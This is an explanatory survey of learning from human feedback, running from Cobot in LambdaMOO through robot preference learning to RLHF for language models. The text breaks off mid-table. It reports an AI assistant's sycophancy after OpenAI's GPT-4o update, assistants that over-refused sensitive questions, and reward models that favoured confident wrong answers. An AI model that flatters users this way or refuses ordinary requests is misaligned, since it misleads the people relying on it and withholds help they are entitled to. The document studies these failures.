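LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world modelled on a mansion, in which each room is a chat channel. People can type actions as well as speech. For example, typing "comfort buster" tells everyone in the room that the user is comforting Buster. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with between five and twenty people. At first it responded only when someone addressed it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) covers the period from 10 May to 10 October 2000, when Cobot also acted unprompted and learned from people's reactions.

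Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

| Type of action | Number | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Nothing |
| Topic starter | 4 | Proposed sports or politics as a topic, or quoted a newspaper's sports or politics section |
| Roll call | 2 | Started a local word game, in which one user announces a theme such as "tired of Lewinsky" and those who agree join in; Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation |
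| Social commentary | 1 | Made a remark such as "It sure is quiet" |
| Introduction | 1 | Introduced two users it had not seen interact |

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also counted some actions that people already used to express approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them smaller values. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action until it chose another, so the credit window was several minutes long, compared with less than a second on Nexi. This caused some errors, because Cobot was still answering people in the meantime. If someone hugged it for a witty reply, the credit went to its last unprompted action.

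### A separate learner for each person

Cobot kept a separate value function and policy for each user, and trained them only on that user's feedback. In each policy, every action had a weight for each feature of the situation, such as how active the user was, how many of the user's usual companions were present and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. One feature was always 1, so its weights reflected what the user liked regardless of the situation. All weights started at zero, which made the nine actions equally likely at first. Cobot chose each action using a mixture of the policies of the people in the room.

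Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, give three reasons for not training a single value function on everyone's feedback. First, people have different tastes, and a single learner would have had to discover for itself how much depends on who is present. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 examples a month, and people lose interest if their training has no visible effect. With about 250 users, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to learn one by one. Third, the researchers expected a few people to give far more feedback than the rest, and did not want them to dominate Cobot's behaviour.

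The number of combinations is a weaker argument than it looks. Cobot's policies were based on weighted sums, so a single learner of the same kind would have needed only nine extra weights per user, or about 2,250 in all. Its main difficulty would have been telling users' preferences apart. If one user punished a roll call while another who loved roll calls was present, the learner would have lowered the weight of roll calls for both. Cobot avoided this because each reward came with its sender's name, whereas Knox's button presses gave only a number.

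### What Cobot learned

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, or 5%, received feedback. Of the 254 people who responded at least once, 218 gave feedback on 20 or fewer actions, and 15 on 50 or more. For the vast majority of these people, the learned policy kept all nine actions about equally likely. That is unsurprising, since 20 responses over nine actions is about two per action.

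Two of the most active trainers, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M and User S, had clear preferences:

| | User M | User S |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 594 | 69 |
| Preferred type of action | Roll calls | Social commentary |
| Probability in the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Probability in a uniform policy | 0.22 (two actions) | 0.11 (one action) |
| Entropy of the learned policy | 0.03 | 1.93 |

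Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, from 0 if it always takes the same action to about 2.2 if all nine actions are equally likely. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would have given an entropy of at least 0.69, so M's policy must have settled almost entirely on one of them. S's policy gave one action a probability of 0.38 and spread the rest nearly evenly. If it had spread the remaining 0.62 exactly evenly over the other eight actions, its entropy would have been 1.95.

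Isbell and colleagues checked whether these policies affected what Cobot did. For M and S separately, they compared how often Cobot took each action when that user was present with how often it took the action over the whole period. Cobot's behaviour shifted clearly towards the preferences of the user who was present. The ranking of actions by average reward agreed almost perfectly with the ranking in the learned policy for M, and very strongly for S.

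This is good evidence that the learning worked, but M and S are favourable examples, because they trained Cobot a lot and knew what they wanted. The comparison also does not show that the two users were happy with the result. It compares the policy with the same rewards that produced it, and the researchers report no separate measure of satisfaction.

Most of what Cobot learned was also simpler than what Nexi learned. M wanted one action, roll calls, whatever else was going on, while Nexi's behaviours required different actions as the object moved.

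Four other users seemed to want different things in different situations. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been many or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User C had strong preferences about what Cobot did while other people were making roll calls. User B's responses depended somewhat on whether friends were present. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it to behave differently there than in the Living Room.

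To find these cases, the researchers treated each feature's nine weights as a vector and measured its angle from the vector of the user's general preferences, which also had nine weights. At 0 degrees, the feature only strengthens the user's existing preferences, and a larger angle means it changes them. The angles ranged from 10 degrees for B to 40 for O. The researchers knew these users and thought the results made sense, but they call that evidence anecdotal. The weights were also small for some of the four users. These results suggest that ordinary users can teach a rule that depends on the situation, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for M.

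### Sharing control among people who disagree

Suppose everyone in the room has an equal share in the mixture. The figures for M and S then give the following probabilities, if S's policy spreads its remaining choices evenly:

| People present | M's favourite roll call | Social commentary |
|---|---|---|
| M only | 0.99 | Almost 0 |
| S only | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| M and S | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| M and four people with uniform policies | 0.29 | 0.09 |

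M gave over eight times as much feedback as S but has no larger share. The extra feedback only makes M's policy more definite. The last row shows a drawback of equal shares. People who have never expressed a preference still dilute the wishes of those who have.

A learner that pooled everyone's feedback would have given M much more weight than S. If they were the only two trainers, M would supply 594 of the 663 responses (90%), and 85% of the feedback measured by the total size of rewards and punishments. Suppose each of M's responses was +1 for a roll call and each of S's was −1. The average would be (594 − 69)/663 = +0.79, so a learner that did not know who was present would keep making roll calls even when S was alone with it. M's share would be smaller with all 254 people in the pool, but M still responded to 19% of the actions that received any feedback.

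Isbell and colleagues refer to Shelton (2000), *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, for the details of how Cobot combined policies. Shelton argues that rewards from different people are not comparable, so someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large as another person's should not get twice the control. One person's rewards can still show which policies that person prefers, so Shelton's method learns each person's preferences separately and turns them into votes. Everyone present has the same total vote but can put more of it toward the situations that matter most to them.

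One of Shelton's simulations shows why this can work better than adding up the rewards. An agent moves along a corridor with a one-way door at each end that leads back to the middle. One person rewards it for going through the left door, and another rewards it for going through the right.

- If the agent adds the rewards together, it does equally well by circling through either door, so it can use the left door forever and never satisfy the second person.
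- If it averages the two ideal policies, it is as likely to step left as right throughout the corridor, and it spends most of its time wandering near the middle.
- With Shelton's votes, both people spend most of their vote on the middle of the corridor. The agent picks a direction there at random and then goes all the way round. If one person leaves, it switches to the other's door without further training.

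Shelton tested this only in simulation. Isbell and colleagues describe Cobot's algorithm as a variant of a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly as COACH does, so Cobot may not have divided votes in exactly this way. The difference probably mattered little, because each of Cobot's remarks is complete in itself. An agent that steps left and then right ends up where it started, but Cobot could make a roll call for M and then a social comment for S without either spoiling the other.

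### One algorithm run many times in parallel

Isbell and colleagues say that Cobot can be viewed as many separate learning processes running in parallel, one for each user, so it is a case of separate training. It supports the claim that human reward alone can produce different policies from the same algorithm, since M's and S's learners had the same update rule, nine actions and kinds of feature. The researchers first tuned the settings in a private room with a few friendly users. The people who then trained Cobot, unlike Knox, were mostly ordinary members of the community with their own ideas of what it should do.

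The researchers deliberately kept different people's reward signals separate, so Cobot does not show that a single pooled signal can convey conflicting wishes. It also does not test whether one learner can resist forgetting. Cobot could return to M's preferences after months of feedback from other people, but that feedback had never changed M's weights.

### Why average reward fell as Cobot learned

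Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds. Cobot's fell over the five months, even though its policies came to match what M and S had rewarded. Total feedback, rewards plus punishments, also fell, for all users combined and for M and S individually. Growing disapproval alone cannot explain the drop in feedback, because more punishment would have raised the total.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people's tastes change, and LambdaMOO's users value novelty, so a remark that amuses them at first may later annoy them. The second is that people stop responding once Cobot behaves as they wish, just as trainers in other experiments gave less praise for a behaviour that had become routine.

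Better behaviour can earn less reward. Suppose that at first 110 out of 1,000 actions are M's favourite roll call, and M gives +1 for half of them and ignores everything else. The average reward is 55/1,000 = 0.055. Later, Cobot makes 500 such roll calls in 1,000 actions, but M rewards only one in 20 of them. The average falls to 25/1,000 = 0.025, so a designer comparing the two versions by average reward would keep the untrained one, even though the trained one does what M wants more than four times as often.

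However, M may have stopped responding because Cobot was behaving well, because training it had become dull, or because M had tired of roll calls but didn't bother to punish them. In the last case, the probability of 0.99 would reflect a preference M no longer had. The other measures Isbell and colleagues used cannot rule this out, because they also depend on M's past feedback. To find out, the researchers would have needed evidence from outside the training signal, which they could have collected by occasionally asking M to choose between a roll call and another remark.

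## Simulated and real robots taught by human comparisons

Asking M to choose between a roll call and another remark would have been a check on Cobot's training. Other researchers have used such choices as the training signal. The person sees two short recordings of the learner's behaviour and says which is better, instead of watching it live and pressing a button to approve.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to teach simulated robots and Atari players. Their approach differs from TAMER's in what the person judges and in how the learner uses that judgement.

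### From a choice between clips to a policy

Three processes run at the same time. The learner acts while software records it. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips and may also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

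If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the model takes the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to be

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings use a similar idea, with the difference between two players' ratings in place of the difference between R₁ and R₂.

Suppose a trainer wants a one-legged robot to do a backflip. In clip 1 it hops forward, and in clip 2 it tips backwards and falls over. The model currently predicts R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, so it gives clip 1 a probability of 0.73. The trainer chooses clip 2. Fitting the model means raising the probability of the choice the trainer actually made. The steepest way to do this raises R₂ and lowers R₁ by equal amounts, in proportion to the 0.73 that the model placed on the wrong answer. With a step size of ½, the sums change as follows:

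| | R₁ | R₂ | Probability of clip 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| After one step | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| After two steps | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The model now agrees with the trainer. Tipping backwards earns more predicted reward than before, so the robot does it more often, and later clips give the trainer better attempts to choose between. (In a real network the sums don't move independently, because the same weights produce the predictions for every clip.)

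Slow reactions aren't a problem with recorded clips, so the designer doesn't need a credit window but still has to choose the clip length. A clip of under two seconds from the Bowling game could easily end before the pins fall.

Comparisons should also be less affected when trainers raise their standards. An owner who has lost patience with the dog's detour may scold it, but will still prefer the detour to a trampled flowerbed when shown both. Christiano and colleagues found that it was much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. When a program gave the feedback instead, a model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

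The drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether either clip was good. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted probability that a person prefers either clip. In a task that can end early, such a constant would give the learner a reason to finish sooner or keep going longer. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing early endings, although their stated reason was that stopping the simulator when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games. In this respect their test of human feedback was stricter than the one on Nexi, whose trainer could also teach by moving the object.

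On the robot tasks, the discount factor γ was 0.995, so the learner counted a reward 100 steps away at 61% of its value, whereas Nexi considered only the next reward. The trainer therefore doesn't have to approve every step on the way to a goal, but the learner may again find endless loops. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

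### A backflip, a one-legged run and a car that keeps level

Christiano and colleagues ran their main experiments on standard tasks with a hidden score, such as moving a robot to the right as fast as possible. They then taught three behaviours for which no score existed.

| Learner | New behaviour | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time | 900 |
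| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot | Moving forward on one leg | 800 |
| Driver in the racing game Enduro | Staying level with other cars | About 1,300 |

Each behaviour took about an hour of human time or less. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, as Knox had with Nexi. The evidence consists of videos and brief descriptions. The Enduro driver, for example, is described as staying almost exactly level with moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode" but faltering when the background changed.

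The researchers say they used "the same parameters as in the previous experiments". In context, "parameters" means settings such as learning rates, not the weights the networks had learned. The phrase also can't mean that all three behaviours used a single algorithm, because the robots and the game used different reinforcement-learning algorithms and different reward networks, and the three learners had different inputs and actions.

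The better evidence comes from comparing each new behaviour with the standard task for the same learner. Hopper learned to move right in one experiment and to do backflips in another. The Enduro driver learned to overtake as many cars as possible in one run and to avoid overtaking in another. The settings stayed the same within each pair, and the inputs and actions apparently did too. Overtaking is right in one Enduro task and wrong in the other, so the human comparisons must have caused the difference in behaviour.

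The researchers trained each behaviour separately, with a new policy, new comparisons and a new reward model. Hopper did not have to move right again after it had learned the backflip.

Unlike the Nexi experiment, the standard tasks included trainers who had no part in designing the algorithm. For six of the eight robot tasks, contractors who knew neither the algorithm nor the simulated robots gave the feedback after reading a description of one or two sentences. Their feedback was usually only slightly less effective than feedback from a program that answered according to the hidden score. It was more effective for the Ant robot, apparently because the instructions told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and on the Atari game Qbert the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short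 clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

### PEBBLE: the same robot, opposite behaviours

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) present a method of the same name, designed to reduce the number of human comparisons. The robot begins by exploring without human feedback, earning an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips people compare show more than random twitching. The method also reuses old experience by recalculating the reward for everything the robot has done so far whenever the reward model changes.

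The researchers trained several behaviours themselves, comparing one-second clips and spending at most an hour of human time. Swinging a pole on a cart took 50 comparisons, waving a front leg on a four-legged robot took 200, and Hopper's backflip took 50. Christiano and colleagues had needed 18 times as many for the backflip, but the trainers and simulated environments were different, so PEBBLE may not account for the whole reduction. PEBBLE also did better in a controlled comparison with a program as teacher. On three locomotion tasks, it used 1,400 comparisons to match a learner trained on the true reward, while a version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward equivalent even with more feedback.

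The paper gives one sentence to its most useful result for the claim about several behaviours. The researchers trained the same robot to perform variations on a task, "waving different legs or spinning in opposite directions". A clip that is better for a clockwise spin is worse for an anticlockwise one, so the two spins conflict as directly as "face the ball" and "look away" do for the toy robot.

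Here too, each behaviour had its own reward model and policy. The published procedure starts with a new reward model and an empty list of preferences. It also uses different learning rates for different robots, from 0.0001 for the four-legged one to 0.001 for the cheetah. The algorithm therefore seems to have stayed the same across behaviours taught to one robot, but not across all the robots.

PEBBLE would be useful to a trainer who wanted to move on to a second behaviour because, unlike Deep COACH, it stores the person's feedback separately from the record of what the learner did. The trainer could discard the preferences for spinning clockwise, keep the recordings, and use a new reward model to score them for spinning the other way. This might reduce the practice the robot needs, but it wouldn't preserve the first behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel did not test this approach.

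They describe the work as a step towards letting anyone, including non-experts, teach real robots, but their results give limited support for this. In the simulated robot-arm tasks, the teacher was a program, which could answer up to 25,000 or 50,000 questions for the two most demanding tasks. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate a person would take 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000.

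### What "better" can leave out

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that each comparison relates only the two recordings in it, that forcing a choice can be a burden, and that short clips are often ambiguous. In their method, a person scores whole attempts from 0 to 10 and the software turns the scores into comparisons, so 100 scored attempts can yield 4,950 pairs. Scores bring back the problem of drifting standards, so the interface shows similar earlier attempts beside each new one and lets the person correct old scores. Most of the tests comparing this method with PEBBLE used a program as the teacher.

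A reward model that scores each step in isolation can't take account of what the robot has already done. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes teaching Hopper a double backflip with 300 human comparisons. The reward model needed the earlier steps because the robot's current position doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation. A learner whose reward model lacked this history failed. Nexi could not have learned to circle an object twice for much the same reason. People watched whole clips of Hopper, so their comparisons could reflect the earlier steps, and the model could use that information because it took in a sequence.

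### Good and bad on a real robot arm

Simulated robots can practise for millions of steps. A real robot arm is slower and can break things, so researchers usually don't train it from scratch.

In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) went back to having the trainer judge one action at a time. Their method, SEED, learns to predict the trainer's rating of −1, 0 or +1, as TAMER does, but each action is a ready-made skill, such as picking up an object at a given position. Early in training, a screen shows the skill and position the robot has chosen, and the trainer rates the choice before the arm moves. If the trainer rates it "bad", the arm doesn't move. Knox and colleagues had tried something similar in 2012 with a robot, Nexi, that named its next action aloud.

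One person trained the arm twice on each of three real tasks, including sweeping a toy into a dustpan and putting a toy away in a drawer. This is close to what Knox did, with a harder kind of task, but it is weaker evidence for an unchanged algorithm because the inputs and available skills depended on the task. The researchers also programmed a small penalty of −0.1 for choosing a position away from any object relevant to the task, so the reward was not entirely human.

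People can also correct a robot by taking over its controls when they see something going wrong. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each takeover as a preference and uses it to guide the policy directly. The robot also has a programmed task reward, so the person's preference is again only part of what it learns from.

### One policy that can change behaviour on request

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, came closer to having one learner hold several behaviours. They started from the problem that a single overall preference can be ambiguous. Suppose there are two recordings of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic.

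In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), people compare pairs of recordings separately on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or damage. In some tasks, they write the criteria themselves. The reward model takes the criterion as text input and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each criterion separately. For the toast task, people made 1,477 comparisons, about five for each of 295 pairs of recordings, under 41 different labels. Each judgement took a little over half as long as giving one overall preference, because people could watch the videos once and give several answers.

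The policy then learns by imitation. It receives the scores for each recorded attempt and learns to reproduce what the robot did. Bad attempts are also useful because they show the policy what low-scoring behaviour looks like. After training, a user requests a behaviour by setting the scores. In the task of putting a cube in one of three bowls, a user might set the score for the orange bowl to 2.0, the blue to −0.5 and the yellow to −0.3, where 0 is the average attempt and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

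The requested scores act as a cue, like the spoken word for Terence. Given these scores, one policy put the cube in whichever of the three bowls the user asked for. The policies trained by the other methods could not do this. The data for this task were 400 recorded attempts and 250 compared pairs. Across the four real-robot tasks, FPL's average performance was 38 percentage points above that of the next best method, with 20 trials per method.

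A simulated task shows more clearly what the separate criteria contributed. The robot had to place a nut on one of two pegs. The training data included fast and slow demonstrations for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. FPL used 100 compared pairs, each judged on speed and on the choice of peg. The researchers compared it with the same method using one overall preference per pair, first with the same number of pairs and then with the same number of judgements.

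| Feedback | Success, right peg | Time relative to FPL | Success, left peg | Time relative to FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria (FPL) | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 89% | 1.56 | 97% | 1.55 |
| Overall preference, same number of judgements | 95% | 1.55 | 96% | 1.61 |

FPL placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had, combining the speed of one set of examples with the target of the other. Torne and colleagues also present FPL as the only method that could be steered to either peg. Only FPL could be steered for speed, but the success rates suggest that the policies trained on one overall preference could also switch pegs. This is probably because they could be asked for a high or a low score. If a high score means the right peg, asking for a low one produces the left. High and low scores can't cover three bowls, which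 fits the failure of the other methods on the cube task.

FPL is a good example of one learner acquiring several behaviours, with some qualifications. The behaviours were variations within a task. Toast, shorts and table-setting each had their own criteria and data, and the researchers changed how often the reward model sampled the video between tasks. The real-robot policies started from a large model already trained to control robots, and most tasks added 100 or more demonstrations. The policy also learned all its variations from one pool of data, so it never had to keep an old behaviour while learning a new one from fresh feedback alone. Adding a criterion would mean retraining the policy.

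### One reward model for many robots and tasks

Other groups have tried to share the reward model instead of the policy. Given a typed instruction such as "put the marker in the holder", the model evaluates the robot's performance from a video. *VLP* (2025) conditions a preference model on an instruction in this way. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations and language to train one reward model for different people's preferences, partly because learning from comparisons can take thousands of answers for a single reward function.

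Such a model is useful only if its scores depend on the instruction. Most robot recordings show successes, so a model trained on them could learn to give high scores to any competent movement. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A recording of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failure if the instruction was to pick up a spoon. They also cut successful recordings short to create examples of partial progress. They trained their models on 45,000 episodes to give scores from 1 to 5, and one of them ranked first among 22 models on a test set that people had checked. A robot did better when it learned from the larger model's scores than from those of a leading commercial model, but not as well as when it learned from a person's rewards.

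*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and added comparisons. Software built all of these, without a person judging any pair. It set a success beside a failure, and a recording that matched the instruction beside one that didn't. It also played part of a success backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work.

The researchers then tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, including some from robots that were not in its training data. They measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Without comparisons, the model scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. A score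 of 0.64 would mean that the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

Liang and colleagues next tested whether a real robot could learn from these judgements. On a one-stage task, a pretrained policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to RoboReward often giving the full reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

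These results show that one reward model can judge many tasks when an instruction names the task. They provide less evidence about whether one policy can learn many tasks from people, because the robot practised each task in a separate run. People's role also changed. They recorded the demonstrations and wrote the instructions, but during practice they only put the objects back in place, so a trainer who dislikes how the robot does a task has no way to give it that feedback as it practises.

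## Language models: many behaviours from one reward model

The shared reward models for robots scored many tasks, but each robot still practised one task at a time. One reward model can train a chat assistant's single policy to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests, summarise articles and keep a suitable tone. People teach all these behaviours with the same kind of judgement, so language models are the largest example of teaching one learner several behaviours by human reward.

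A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's reply. The rest works as it did for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, except that people compare pairs of replies instead of clips.

The user's request, or prompt, is the cue. "Summarise this article" and "help me rob a bank" put the learner in different states, as the green and red lamps do for the toy robot, so people can reward a summary for the first and a refusal for the second without contradiction. But as with any neural network, training on one kind of request can change the replies to another.

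A language model also learns less from human reward than Nexi did. It has already learned from a huge amount of text and can write both summaries and refusals, much as AIBO could already dig, so people mostly teach it when to do each.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which then counted as the worse of the pair. The first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

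The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences between the models reflect the mix and not the amount of data. A reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing about harmful requests would get about half the pairs right by chance. To do much worse, it has to consistently score the wrong reply higher. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will probably score a detailed plan above a refusal. One trained only on harmlessness will probably give an evasive reply the higher score even when the request is innocent.

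Reward models trained on both kinds of data could do well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model in effect classifies the request and then scores the reply by the standard for that kind of request. If so, the request works like Terence's spoken command.

Among seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the larger ones were more accurate on both kinds of data and less sensitive to the mix. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. The larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so at recognising which behaviour is called for.

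Adding summarisation caused no such conflict. The researchers added human comparisons of summaries from an earlier project, and large reward models trained on the combined data performed as well on both summaries and conversations as models trained on only one of the two. The researchers did not report training an assistant on the combination, so this result applies only to the reward models.

### From the reward model to the assistant

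In Bai and colleagues' experiments, an assistant trained only for helpfulness was much easier to provoke into harmful replies than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which was also very helpful. The two assistants were trained by the same method on different human comparisons. This is the 2013 claim on a larger scale, except that a model of people's choices supplied the rewards instead of people giving them directly.

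Training for harmlessness also interfered with helpfulness. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected data. A short refusal is easy to learn and scores well on a harmful request. Because the workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, the data contained few examples of good replies to such requests, such as explaining why the request was harmful. The assistants therefore learned what to avoid and applied it too widely.

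The researchers partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They changed the situations the learner encountered without changing the update rule, as Knox did when he moved the object in front of Nexi.

After training, the assistants also wrote more positively about all the racial and religious groups in a test, although the workers' instructions were about helpfulness, honesty and harm.

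The best test of retention involved programming. Bai and colleagues took models that had learned to write Python from public code and gave them the usual training from human feedback, which contained very little code. On a standard set of programming problems, the largest model did slightly better afterwards, while smaller models generally did worse. So training with human reward need not erase a large model's existing skill. But the models had learned to program by imitation, so the result doesn't show whether one behaviour taught by human reward survives training in another.

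For about five weeks, the researchers collected new comparisons from their latest assistants and updated the system roughly weekly. Each time, they combined the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. The project therefore didn't test whether an assistant could keep the previous week's behaviour while learning only from the current week's feedback.

The score also reflects people's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. In one written test, the reward model scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of American elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

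Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) still used human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. Only its helpfulness training is therefore evidence about what people can teach.

### Safe RLHF: separate scores and a moving weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used several human signals instead of one. Crowdworkers compared each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer beats a refusal on helpfulness but loses to it on harmlessness.

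A reward model learns the helpfulness choices and a cost model learns the harmlessness choices. The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero, with harmful replies above it and harmless ones below. The assistant then tries to maximise

reward − λ × cost

where λ sets how much harm counts. Suppose it receives one harmful request and one that is delicate but legitimate.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 5 |
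|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: full answer | 4 | +2 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Harmful request: refusal | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Delicate request: full answer | 4 | −0.5 | 4.25 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Delicate request: refusal | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The assistant answers both requests when λ is 0.5, refuses only the harmful one when λ is 2, and refuses both when λ is 5. Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost is above a limit and lowering it once the average is below. The learner still receives one number at any moment, but the weight of cost relative to reward in that number changes as λ does.

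The limit on the average cost lets safe replies offset harmful ones. If delicate and harmful requests are equally common and the assistant always answers the delicate one, it could answer the harmful one in full 62.5% of the time and still have an average cost of zero. Dai and colleagues can add a safety margin to the average, and a margin of 1.25 would rule out every harmful answer in this example. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit, including one that applies it to the whole distribution of costs.

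The researchers used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People's ratings in direct comparisons imply that they would prefer the final model's reply to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts designed to expose the model's weaknesses, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the separate scores alone.

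Two further comparisons better isolate the effect of the design. In the first round, the researchers also collected a single overall preference for each pair and trained an assistant on those preferences. That assistant became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights favoured one aim at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the moving weight. GPT-4, another language model, judged these comparisons, although people had supplied the training labels.

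The best argument for separate scores is that they make the trainers' job clearer. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. Someone choosing between a useful but dangerous reply and a safe but useless one must decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness, and people decide this differently. Separate scores also let a designer change that balance later without collecting new judgements.

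The best argument for one reward model is that it needs no new components for each new behaviour. Bai and colleagues could add summaries just by adding comparisons. In Safe RLHF, a third aim with its own limit would need another model and another multiplier, which is the kind of algorithmic modification the 2013 claim rules out.

Safe RLHF's results don't count directly against Bai and colleagues' design, because Bai and colleagues' workers never had to give one overall preference. They judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others, and the prompt indicated to the reward model which standard applied. The largest models in that study also combined the two most easily, and Dai and colleagues tested only a much smaller model.

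*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that learning from comparisons forces the cost model to give one of two harmless replies a higher cost, and shows two safe replies that the model scored as unsafe. Dai and colleagues' safety labels should push both costs below zero even when one reply ranks above the other, so the objection concerns how well this works in practice. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains the cost model directly on labelled examples.

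### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. In April 2025 it changed the mix of signals for GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short first account, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail on 2 May 2025.

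The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the first account, such ratings were part of the company's usual training, so the new part may have been a separate signal with its own weight. The model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a weighted sum, this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9.

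| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
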